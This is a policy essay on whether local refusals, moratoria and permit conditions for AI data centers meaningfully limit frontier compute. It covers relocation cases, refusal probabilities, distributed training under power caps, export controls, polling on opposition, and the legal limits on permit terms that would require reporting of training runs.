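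Dollar values are a poor guide to computing capacity. By rough industry estimates, a 1 GW AI campus costs around $50 billion with its chips and perhaps a quarter of that without them. Heatmap's $260 billion could therefore represent anywhere from about 5 GW to about 20 GW, depending on whether developers included chips in the values they announced. Heatmap considers its total an undercount, because only about 60 percent of projects disclose a value.

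In an earlier count that included power demand, Heatmap found that developers canceled 25 projects in 2025 after local opposition, up from six in 2024 and two in 2023 (Gizmodo, *Data center project cancellations quadrupled in 2025 as locals fight back*, 2026). Those 25 projects would have needed at least 4.7 GW, almost a quarter of the 20.4 GW that Epoch AI's 99 tracked sites need today, including cooling.

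Some of the capacity that local governments refuse would never have been built anyway. TechInsights' *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026) put announced data center capacity at over 200 GW worldwide but forecast that just over 100 GW would open within five years. Developers often propose more sites than they need, or announce a campus before they have a customer or a grid connection. If a county refuses one of these projects, frontier compute may not fall at all.

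Projects also run late for reasons unrelated to local opposition. More than a quarter of 110 data center projects due to open in 2025 were delayed, according to the research firm Sightline, cited in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). When a tracker lists a protest at a late project, readers can't easily tell whether the protest or a shortage of transformers caused the delay.

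Industrial Info Resources (2026) lists 2,441 American data centers, worth $2.48 trillion, that developers plan to start building between 2026 and 2028. The canceled projects that Heatmap counted are worth about a tenth as much. The two companies value projects differently, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that local opposition now affects a meaningful part of the industry's plans.

### Growth at the largest sites

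The largest sites have grown quickly throughout this period. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for IT power at a single site doubles about every ten months, and the record for computing capacity every seven. Capacity grows faster because newer chips do more work per watt.

Epoch AI projects that Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin will be the largest site in 2028, with 2,263 MW. The five largest planned sites total 9.1 GW, about twice as much as the five largest have now.

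This growth is weaker evidence than it looks that refusals fail to limit frontier compute. The biggest campuses take just under two years to go from empty land to operation, so the sites that set records in 2026 mostly got approval in 2024 or earlier, when organized opposition was much rarer. A wave of refusals in 2026 would mainly affect growth in 2028.

There is weak evidence that growth will slow by then. If the record kept doubling every ten months from Colossus 2's present 1,246 MW, it would reach about 4,300 MW in spring 2028, nearly double what Epoch AI projects for Fairwater Wisconsin. But Epoch AI includes planned sites only once construction has started, and a company could still start a larger one. If growth does slow, power supply would be as likely a cause as zoning.

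One refusal hardly affects the size of the largest data center. If Memphis had kept out Colossus 2, the largest site today would be New Carlisle, which is 17 percent smaller, a difference of less than three months' growth at the recent pace. But if every large site had opened six months late, the largest at any given time would be about a third smaller.

### How eight of the largest sites got local approval

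The five largest sites today and the five largest planned sites total eight, because Colossus 2 and New Carlisle are in both groups.

| Site | IT power (MW) | Main local decision | Dispute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,246; 1,531 by 2027 | Limited zoning review, since it reuses an industrial building | Air pollution from gas turbines across the border in Mississippi | Operating |
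| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037; 1,925 by 2028 | County approvals and tax breaks in an area planned for industry | Some, over farmland and groundwater | Operating and growing |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 | City and county tax abatements | Little organized opposition at first | Operating |
| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | 676 | A business park that already allowed data centers | Mainly over on-site gas power | Operating |
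| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 636 | City zoning in Fayetteville | Mainly over power lines and water | Operating |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 by 2028 | Village approval on land assembled for a Foxconn factory | Limited | Partly operating |
| Stargate New Mexico | 1,750 by 2028 | County vote on up to $165 billion in bonds | Lawsuits and objections over water and air | Under construction |
| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | 1,632 by 2028 | Parish approval with strong state support | Mainly over new gas plants | Under construction |

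The list includes only sites that companies are running or building, so no local government stopped any of these eight. A campus that lost its rezoning vote in 2024 would not be on it. The list is more useful for showing what kind of land the companies chose.

Developers of several frontier data centers picked places that were unlikely to refuse them. Mount Pleasant, the village that hosts Fairwater Wisconsin, had cleared land for a Foxconn electronics factory that never reached its promised size, and it badly wanted another large taxpayer. New Albany had spent years attracting data centers to its business park. Louisiana rewrote zoning rules and passed a sales tax exemption to win Hyperion, according to Kump (2026), in *Where Do the Data Centers Go When Every Town Says No?*, an essay on a personal blog. Nearly a quarter of the residents of Hyperion's parish live in poverty.

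The main disputes have often been about electricity rather than land use. At Colossus 2, opponents had few zoning decisions to contest, so they fought the air permits for the turbines. This gave them less leverage than a county board has when it votes on a rezoning, because an air agency normally has to approve an application that meets the standards.

Local officials came closest to having a real choice in New Mexico. Doña Ana County's commissioners voted 4–1 for the bonds in September 2025, after long public opposition. If two more had voted no, the bonds would have failed, but the developer might have continued without them or moved the project to Texas, a few miles away.

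Some places that accepted frontier data centers might refuse them now. In December 2025 the St. Joseph County council, which had welcomed Amazon's New Carlisle campus, rejected a rezoning for another large data center nearby. Stargate's Michigan campus is the clearest case of a frontier site that went ahead after an initial local refusal, and Saline Township's refusal lasted only about a month.

### Where refused projects went

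In 2025 Microsoft asked the village of Caledonia, Wisconsin, to rezone 244 acres near a power plant for a data center. Residents objected, and in October the company withdrew before the village board's final vote, saying it would look for another site in the region. Three months later the neighboring village of Mount Pleasant approved plans for 15 more Microsoft data center buildings.

Microsoft already owned land in Mount Pleasant and might have built there anyway, so the 15 buildings are not necessarily a replacement for Caledonia. But the company probably lost little capacity, because it kept expanding next door, on what should become the largest AI site in Epoch AI's database.

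The developer Beale Infrastructure planned Project Blue, a data center on 290 acres outside Tucson, Arizona. Pima County approved the sale and rezoning of the land in June 2025. Beale also wanted Tucson to annex the site so that the city could supply it with recycled water for cooling. In August the city council unanimously refused.

After Tucson's vote, Beale kept the site under county jurisdiction and switched to a cooling design that needs far less water. State utility regulators approved a power agreement for the project in December. The following month Beale won a rezoning for another campus in Marana, northwest of Tucson, where opponents later failed to force a referendum. Tucson's vote reduced the project's water use and delayed the developer by some months, but it did not remove the project from the area.

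The Boulder City, Nevada, project relocated the fastest. Kump recounts that the city's planning commission voted 6–1 in May 2026 against advancing a data center on city land. In June the federal Bureau of Land Management approved the project on 88.5 acres of nearby public land, which is exempt from the city's zoning. The developer withdrew its city application in July.

Opponents had more lasting success in Prince William County, Virginia, against a 2,100-acre data center plan near the Manassas battlefield. The county approved the rezoning in December 2023, but a judge voided it in August 2025 because the county had not given proper notice of the hearing. QTS, one of the developers, abandoned the project in July 2026, according to S&P Global.

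QTS is also building a very large campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, but work there began well before it gave up in Virginia, so calling it a replacement would be a guess. A national developer decides every year how much to build and where. When one site falls through, the developer may instead add a building to each of three other campuses, and nobody outside the company can trace that shift.

In the first three of these four disputes, the same company found a way to build in the same area within a year, though well-known disputes are not a representative sample. Kump reports that after the November votes, Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, predicted that investment would go "to other communities that have not shut themselves off".

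### The chance that every site refuses

Suppose that a developer has n suitable sites, and that each local government refuses independently with probability p. The chance that all of them refuse is:

P(all refuse) = pⁿ

This falls quickly as the developer adds sites:

| Chance that each site refuses | 5 sites | 10 sites | 20 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.1% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1.2% |
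| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

If counties decide independently and four out of five refuse, a developer with ten candidate sites still has about a 90 percent chance of finding one that accepts. Independent refusals could keep a campus out of the country only if almost every local government refused.

Refusals also delay developers, and the delay grows well before complete exclusion becomes likely. A developer that tries one site at a time can expect p/(1 − p) refusals before its first approval, where p is the chance that a site is refused. If each refusal takes six months, the average delay is six months when p is 50 percent and two years when p is 80 percent. Large companies reduce the delay by pursuing several sites at once, which is one reason the trackers count so many projects.

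The independence assumption is unrealistic, because officials watch their neighbors and voters read the same news. Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, notes that governments have begun to restrict data centers before anyone proposes one. Imagine that the national mood is equally likely to be hostile, in which case each site refuses with a probability of 90 percent, or friendly, in which case the probability is 10 percent. The average is still 50 percent. But the chance that all ten sites refuse is now:

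0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.1¹⁰ ≈ 17%

It was 0.1 percent when decisions were independent, so a shared change in opinion matters much more than a slightly stricter zoning code in each county.

A state can block all of a developer's sites within its borders at once. Suppose a developer has ten possible sites in one state, each with a 50 percent chance of being refused locally, and the state has a 20 percent chance of imposing a pause. The chance that the developer has nowhere to build rises to about 20 percent. If the developer divides the ten sites equally between two such states that act independently, the chance drops to about 5 percent. Developers can reduce the risk by considering sites in more states, though the best sites may all be in a few states.

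Texas is the most important test. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reported that the state's August order could delay about 300 large data centers but did not affect many others. Cobler's *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (2026) reported that Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits in September. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November and takes office in January, has promised an immediate moratorium until the legislature passes new protections.

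*Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton 2026) cites a CNN figure that about a quarter of the country's planned AI infrastructure is in Texas. The market research firm Cleanview estimates that about 40 percent of pending American data center capacity is in states whose newly elected governors promised to stop or pause construction, as Kump reports. Governors often do less than they promised as candidates, and a pause on new approvals would presumably spare much of what is already under way. But if several of these governors follow through together, developers will lose far more candidate sites than 500 scattered local moratoria could remove.

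### A 25 MW cap and training across sites

A cap leaves developers a different way around, which is to split a training cluster among many small sites. If a limit of 25 MW applies to IT power, 1 GW of computing needs:

1,000 MW ÷ 25 MW = 40 sites

If the limit also covers cooling, each site has only about 21 MW for computing, so the developer needs 48 sites, which means 48 approvals instead of one. If half of all local governments refuse, it will have to try about 96 places.

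The technical difficulty in splitting training across sites is communication between them. In the simplest arrangement, each site trains its own copy of the model, and the sites combine their changes after every round. For a model with a trillion numerical settings, at two bytes each, one set of changes is 2 terabytes. The standard method of combining them requires each of 40 sites to send nearly 4 terabytes per round. That takes about half a minute at 1 terabit per second, which is very fast for a long-distance link. A round of computation may take about as long, so the chips could spend half their time waiting.

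Developers can buy faster links between sites or have the sites communicate less often. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before sharing its changes, which greatly reduces traffic. But the copies diverge between exchanges, so the model may learn somewhat less from the same amount of computing, particularly with many sites.

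Companies already train single models across a few large sites. Google said in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model in more than one data center, and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 that way too. Microsoft has linked its Fairwater campuses in Wisconsin and Georgia with a dedicated fiber network so that both can run parts of one training job. Small groups have trained much smaller models on chips scattered over several continents.

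In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a company could spread a 10 GW training run over about two dozen sites, linked by thousands of kilometers of fiber, without greatly increasing its cost or duration. The sites would average around 400 MW each, 16 times a 25 MW cap. Nobody appears to have trained a frontier model on 40 sites of 25 MW each. Doing so looks possible but wasteful, since each site would need its own substation, cooling plant, network equipment and staff.

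The cap would restrict training models more than running them. Once a company has trained a model, it can run copies at separate sites that hardly need to communicate, so a country full of 25 MW data centers could serve a great many customers.

A power cap also limits computing less over time. If computing capacity at the largest sites doubles every seven months and power doubles every ten months, computing per megawatt doubles roughly every two years, so a 25 MW site in 2030 could hold about four times as much computing capacity as one in 2026. The whole calculation also assumes that every possible host adopts the cap.

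### Building abroad

American companies can also build in other countries. Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100 equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. These were some of its projections in June 2026:

| Site | Country | H100 equivalents | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | United Arab Emirates | 2.0 million | January 2028 |
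| DayOne Nusajaya | Malaysia | 490,000 | October 2026 |
| Start Campus Sines | Portugal | 470,000 | September 2027 |
| Meta Hyperion, for comparison | United States | 3.7 million | January 2028 |

Stargate UAE would be larger than Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which Epoch AI expects to have 1.7 million H100 equivalents in March 2028, so a frontier training cluster outside the United States is realistic. But OpenAI and its partners announced the project in May 2025, before most American localities had restricted data centers, so zoning did not cause it to move abroad. Cheap energy, government money and diplomacy explain its location better.

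Federal export controls are the main limit on moving more compute abroad. Companies need an American license to send the most advanced chips to some countries, including the Emirates. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, well short of what a gigawatt campus needs. Washington can approve more, but if it refuses, a company that a county has turned away will have to build elsewhere in the United States or in a country where the chips need no license.

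Foreign sites have other disadvantages. A company may worry that its models will be stolen, and a host government gains influence over equipment worth tens of billions of dollars. Sites in the Gulf also face the danger of war. Local opposition is spreading abroad too. TechSpot reports that Data Center Watch now follows similar campaigns in Europe, Australia and South Africa.

Legal restrictions make China a poor alternative for American companies, and China's largest sites are still much smaller than the largest American ones. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. If American refusals push compute abroad in the next few years, it is more likely to go to the Gulf, Southeast Asia or Europe, and most of it would still belong to or serve American companies.

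### Refusals compared with power, chips and money

A refusal reduces frontier compute only if suitable sites are in short supply. If chips are the scarcest input, developers will install every available chip somewhere, and refusing a campus only moves the compute to another site. If buildings with power are scarcer, losing a site leaves chips idle.

There is good evidence that some companies are limited more by a shortage of powered buildings than by a shortage of chips. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that the company lacked powered buildings to put chips in, rather than the chips themselves. Manufacturing limits still matter, especially for memory and for the advanced packaging that joins chips together, and which shortage is more limiting can change within a year.

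Epoch AI calls power a key constraint for AI data centers. A county with plenty of farmland may have no spare gigawatt on its grid, so developers have far fewer candidate sites than the amount of open land suggests. In the formula above, electricity largely determines n, and local politics determines p. The two constraints reinforce each other. When a county refuses a site that has a grid connection ready, the developer may need years to find another. If the developer brings its own gas turbines to avoid the wait, neighbors have another reason to object.

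A lack of money seems less likely to stop the largest developers soon. In August 2026, Epoch AI concluded from a study of Anthropic's buildout that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. But it had found in June that spending on equipment and buildings at five of the biggest companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. These companies increasingly depend on lenders and investors, who may demand better terms for projects that a town could block.

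If a 1 GW campus needs $35 billion worth of chips that lose their value over five years, leaving them idle for six months after delivery costs about $3.5 billion in depreciation. A company facing that loss will pay a township generously for a quick approval or keep a second site ready, since either would protect its computing plans for a small fraction of the cost of waiting.

On present evidence, electricity limits frontier compute more than local refusals do, and refusals have mostly moved or delayed projects. A refusal disrupts a project most when the developer has already secured power, chips and customers and needs only county approval. A developer still three years from a grid connection can look for another county while it waits.

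## Whether land use law suits the aims of AI governance

Even if local refusals slowed the growth of frontier compute, they would serve the aims of AI governance only if the slowdown made AI safer or easier to govern. Compute governance means using chips and data centers to control AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that it can help policymakers monitor AI development, influence who gets computing capacity, and enforce rules, for example by withholding compute from a developer that breaks them.

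### How zoning serves each aim

Zoning serves visibility better than it serves the other aims of AI governance. An application shows where a campus will be, how large it will be and often how much power it will need, which is why Epoch AI reads permit files. But it rarely shows who will train models there or which models they will train. Saline Township, for example, had already settled with Related Digital when OpenAI's role in the site became public.

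A county can do little about how computing power is allocated except accept or refuse a building. It cannot reserve chips for safety research, and a 25 MW cap applies equally to careful and reckless AI companies. It also cannot easily tell training from ordinary cloud use, because the same chips can be used to train a model one week and answer customers' questions the next.

Land use law suits the aims of AI governance least well on enforcement. A regulator that discovers a dangerous training run would want to cut off its compute at once, but zoning mostly applies before construction. If a county bans data centers after one has lawfully opened, that data center normally becomes a nonconforming use, which the owner may continue. Some states let localities phase out such uses, usually over years. A county can also revoke a permit if the operator violates its conditions, so its power over an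 operating data center depends largely on which conditions the law lets it impose.

### Whether a halt to construction buys time

People who worry about AI risk disagree online about whether to support data center bans. Supporters point out that the public already has the power to block data centers. A binding federal limit on training would need an act of Congress, and a global one would need a treaty, while a county board can vote on a ban next month. They add that data centers are too large to hide, so other countries could verify a halt.

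Skeptics reply that existing chips would keep running. Companies would use them more efficiently and spend the spare money on research and power supply, so even a full year without new construction might delay frontier models by only a few months. Some progress also comes from the software around a model, such as tools that let it check its own work, and companies can write that software without building a new campus. Supporters can answer that testing it at scale also takes a lot of computing.

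Another worry is that progress would jump when the pause ended, because companies would have better methods and a stockpile of chips. This seems more likely after a short pause than a long one, since chips lose value quickly and few companies would keep buying ones they could not install. But the skeptics are right that the extra months help only if somebody uses them for safety research or legislation.

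A single county's refusal also delays only one company while its competitors carry on, so it may change which company leads without changing the pace of AI development. Whether that makes AI safer depends on which company loses the site, and county boards don't decide applications on that basis.

Local refusals could also push projects somewhere worse. *The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that blocking American sites helps justify putting huge numbers of chips in countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Its author takes existential risk seriously but thinks that people who back the movement against data centers for that reason are mistaken by their own standards. So far, refusals have mostly moved projects within the United States, so the risk of pushing them abroad would come mainly from a much larger number of refusals.

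By contrast, AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* argues that because projects can relocate, only a national halt can solve the problem. It cites a project that met opposition in Memphis and moved across the state line.

### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed such a halt in March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passes laws that ensure:

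- federal review of AI products before their release, to protect workers, privacy, civil rights and "the future of humanity";
- policies that prevent job losses from AI and share its wealth with the public;
- data centers that do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies and create union jobs, with affected communities able to approve or reject each one.

A law would also have to expressly end the moratorium. No statute can guarantee that AI won't displace workers, so in practice the halt would last until Congress decided it had done enough.

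The bill deals with several objections to local bans. It applies nationwide, and because it covers upgrades, companies could not avoid it by putting newer chips in old buildings. It also bans exports of chips for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws, which at present means nearly every country. That would make relocation abroad much harder, but it would also give foreign chipmakers a large opportunity to sell chips in those countries.

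Its definition of an AI data center is more precise than most local ones. Any facility that develops or runs AI models at scale counts, whatever its size. A site also counts on physical features alone if its peak load exceeds 20 MW and it either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack or cools its hardware with liquid. The 20-kilowatt threshold separates AI racks from ordinary ones fairly well. A county could copy the physical test, since an inspector can check wiring and pipes without knowing what the chips compute. But the test would not distinguish sites that train models from sites that run them.

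The bill would reveal little about AI training. The Energy Secretary would report every quarter on each site's water, energy, noise, wages and financing, and could issue subpoenas and conduct inspections. The reports would not have to cover who is training a model or how large the training run is, though Congress could add that requirement in a sentence.

The bill is unlikely to pass for now. Brookings reports that it has gained relatively little support, partly because members of both parties fear falling behind China. All nine House co-sponsors are Democrats, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The bill will lapse in early January if Congress does not act.

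The left is divided too. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) argues that the local campaigns are the start of a nonpartisan working-class coalition and that a moratorium is its natural first demand. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* calls a moratorium a strategic blunder that would probably concentrate wealth further. That is plausible, because a halt would limit supply and raise the value of existing data centers, many of which belong to the largest technology companies. Brookings also prefers oversight to bans, and wants legislators to require more transparency and protect electricity customers. Those measures would help residents without slowing AI development.

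### What local opponents object to

Most Americans do not want a data center nearby. In March 2026, 71 percent opposed having an AI data center built in their area, compared with 53 percent for a nuclear power plant, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. How many of them object to AI itself depends heavily on how the pollster asks:

| Survey | Question | Answers about AI | Other leading answers |
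|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, April 2026 | Opponents' reasons, in their own words | 14 to 27% | Use of resources, 50% |
| Verasight, May 2026 | What people would consider, from a list | Job losses, 44%; AI making society worse, 37% | Energy or water prices, 59%; environment, 50% |
| Milltown Partners, June 2026 | Voters' reasons for opposition | Companies will keep most of the gains, 59% | Rising energy bills, 67% |

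The range in the Gallup row comes from Masley, a blogger who considers advanced AI very dangerous but thinks the backlash is mainly about the buildings. Gallup counted negative views of AI and specific concerns about it separately, and did not report how much the two groups overlapped. The other figures come from Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026) and Bove's *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* (2026).

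Changes over time support Masley. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports that opposition to local data centers rose from 49 to 61 percent between early spring and summer 2026, while the share of people expecting AI to harm the country stayed about the same. Frequent users of AI were much more optimistic about the technology than people who never used it, yet nearly as likely to oppose a local data center. If fear of AI drove the opposition, the two groups should differ more on data centers.

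Miquel Vila, the lead analyst at Data Center Watch, takes the other view. Vila told Bove that many people now oppose data centers without having one nearby because "what they oppose is AI." The Milltown survey seems to support this, since only 8 percent of opponents said they knew of a data center near their home. But Bove also cites a Pew estimate that 38 percent of Americans live within five miles of one, so many opponents probably have a data center nearby and don't know it.

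A randomized experiment in the *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), from the National Security Institute at the University of Virginia, provides better evidence for Vila's view. The researchers compared reactions to data centers, warehouses, landfills and nuclear plants. They concluded that people judged the other three on their own merits but judged data centers by their opinion of the AI industry. The LessWrong post similarly argues that people may not know why they object, and that answering their stated concerns changes few minds.

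AI is most likely the main reason for a minority of data center opponents and a background reason for many more. Distrust of the industry may lead people to believe the worst about a project's water use, even if they wouldn't mention that distrust at a hearing.

### Allies who want something else

These motives matter because concessions that satisfy residents may not address the concerns of people worried about frontier AI. A developer can satisfy many residents by recirculating its cooling water, paying for its own power lines and funding the fire department, none of which reduces compute. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) asked people who did not support a local data center what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, though 22 percent wanted more than $1 million. Related's promises in Saline Township came to about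 $6,000 per resident, most of it for public services, so a developer can plausibly afford offers of this size.

The alliance could also damage the credibility of AI safety, because some popular claims about data centers are false. Masley traces the claim that data centers have raised electricity bills by 267 percent to a wholesale price at one point on the grid, near a closed nuclear plant in New York. If advocates repeat such figures to a county board, legislators may be less willing to listen to them later about training runs. The simplest way to avoid this is for advocates to give their real reasons. More than a third of Verasight's respondents said they would consider AI making society worse, so some people are already receptive to that argument.

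Critics also fear that data center bans will associate AI safety with the left, and that Republicans will then dismiss later proposals as disguised environmentalism. Local opinion shows little sign of this. In the Annenberg survey, majorities of Democrats (69 percent), Republicans (54 percent) and independents (53 percent) opposed local data centers. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reports that Steve Bannon, like Sanders, attacks AI as a threat to working people. Brookings notes that Representative Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, has supported a moratorium in her state.

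The federal bill's sponsors, by contrast, are Sanders and House Democrats. The New Republic's *What Bernie and AOC Get Wrong About Data Centers* warns that politicians who rush to claim the movement may destroy the cross-party support that makes it strong. Advocates who share that worry could support a county's refusal without endorsing the bill.

### What a permit may require

Refusing to permit a data center does not reveal what happens inside the ones that counties approve. Permits with AI safety terms might, but several legal rules make such terms hard to impose.

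Courts generally hold that zoning regulates the use of land, not the person who uses it. In *Dexter v. Town Board of Gates* (1975), New York's highest court rejected a rezoning that benefited only one named supermarket company, because any supermarket would affect the neighborhood in the same way. In *St. Onge v. Donovan* (1988), the court added that zoning conditions may not regulate the details of how a business operates. This distinction is not always clear, since boards often limit opening hours or generator tests. Those limits address effects that neighbors can notice, but a training run may make the same noise as a video service in the same building.

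Federal law also limits what a locality can demand in return for a permit. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), the Supreme Court required an "essential nexus," or real connection, between a condition and the land use problem the locality wants to solve. *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) required the condition's burden to be roughly proportional to the project's effects, and *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013) applied both tests to demands for money.

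In the most recent case, *Sheetz v. El Dorado County* (2024), the California county charged George Sheetz $23,420 toward road improvements before it would issue a building permit for a prefabricated house. State courts held that the *Nollan* and *Dolan* tests did not apply because the county board had set the fee by legislation for all builders. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning. Justice Barrett gave the example of a planning commission that demands the use of a landowner's backyard for its holiday party, which amounts to extortion because the demand has nothing to do with land use.

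A California appeals court still upheld the fee against Sheetz in July 2025, according to Manatt's *Even Under the Nollan/Dolan Test*. Pacific Legal Foundation's *Sheetz after Sheetz*, which criticizes the result, explains that the court relied on the county's traffic studies and on estimates of the trips that each type of building generates. A county could use similar studies to charge a data center for roads or fire protection. It would struggle to calculate a fee for AI risk, because a dangerous model threatens people everywhere, and the size of that threat does not depend on where the data center is.

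The *Nollan* and *Dolan* tests cover demands for property or money, so they may not apply to a duty to report information. A company could argue, however, that its training plans are trade secrets and therefore property. It might also object to forced disclosure under the First Amendment.

### Development agreements

A development agreement avoids some of these problems because the developer consents. The developer can promise things the county could not impose, in return for stable rules. In *Leroy Land Development v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (1991), a federal appeals court held that *Nollan* did not apply to obligations a developer had accepted in a settlement. The county has the most bargaining power when the project needs a rezoning, which it is free to refuse. But not every state authorizes these agreements, and a developer could still claim the county had coerced it.

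The agreement also has to bind the AI company, but a developer or landlord usually signs it, and the AI company arrives later as a tenant or customer. In Abilene, for example, the developer Crusoe built the data center, and Oracle leases it to supply computing capacity to OpenAI. The county would need a promise that every lease and computing contract will contain the same terms.

State law can block local AI rules in either form. In April 2026, the Local Solutions Support Center was tracking 12 AI bills in nine states that would restrict local governments. Most of the right-to-compute bills among them set a very high legal standard for any government "action" that restricts AI, and they define "action" to include a fee, a condition or a test, so they would apply directly to permit terms. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, already overrides local rules adopted since the start of that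 year that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

A new federal law might do the same. The December 2025 executive order would exempt data center infrastructure from its proposed override of state AI laws, but a court could well decide that a requirement to report training runs concerns AI models rather than infrastructure.

### A sample reporting clause

Suppose that a county adds this clause to a conditional use permit for a 1,000 MW campus:

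> The operator must notify the County within 30 days after the start of any training run at the facility that will use more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and must identify the model's developer. The County may suspend this permit if the operator fails to do so.

SB 53 uses the same threshold to define a frontier model. A large campus reaches it quickly. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40 percent of that. With the equivalent of a million H100s, the run takes:

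10²⁶ ÷ (10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 250,000 seconds, or about three days

The notice could therefore arrive almost four weeks after the run ended. The county would learn who trained a large model but would have no chance to object. The county could ask for advance notice, but companies often change their plans and would resist this more strongly. A developer could also split a run between two campuses and argue that neither part crossed the threshold, so the clause should count the whole run wherever it takes place.

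Here is how the clause would probably fare in law:

| Issue | As a permit condition | In a development agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Local power | Doubtful, especially under Dillon's rule, because the clause regulates a business and not land | Better, if state law allows such agreements |
| *Nollan* and *Dolan* | May not apply to reporting alone | Normally no obstacle if the developer agreed freely |
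| State ban on local AI rules | Probably falls | Uncertain |
| Enforcement | A court may find suspension excessive | The parties can agree on a fixed penalty |

The clause would probably fail as a permit condition in most states. Some campaigners would include it anyway because they think a fight over it would make people ask what an untested model is. That might work in a separate resolution. In a permit or a ballot measure, the clause gives the developer another ground to sue, and if it is carelessly drafted, a court could strike down the limits on noise and power too.

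A county could instead ask about swings in a data center's power demand, which affect the grid. During training, thousands of chips pause together to exchange results, so a campus's demand can fall and rise by many megawatts within seconds. A city that runs its own electric utility has an obvious reason to ask for notice of such swings. These reports could suggest when large training runs were taking place, although they would not identify the model, and batteries can smooth out the swings.

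Few counties employ anyone who could assess a training run, so the best terms in an agreement are probably those that a small staff can check: the names of the companies using the site, the number and type of chips installed, and a promise to send the same information to any state or federal office that oversees frontier AI.
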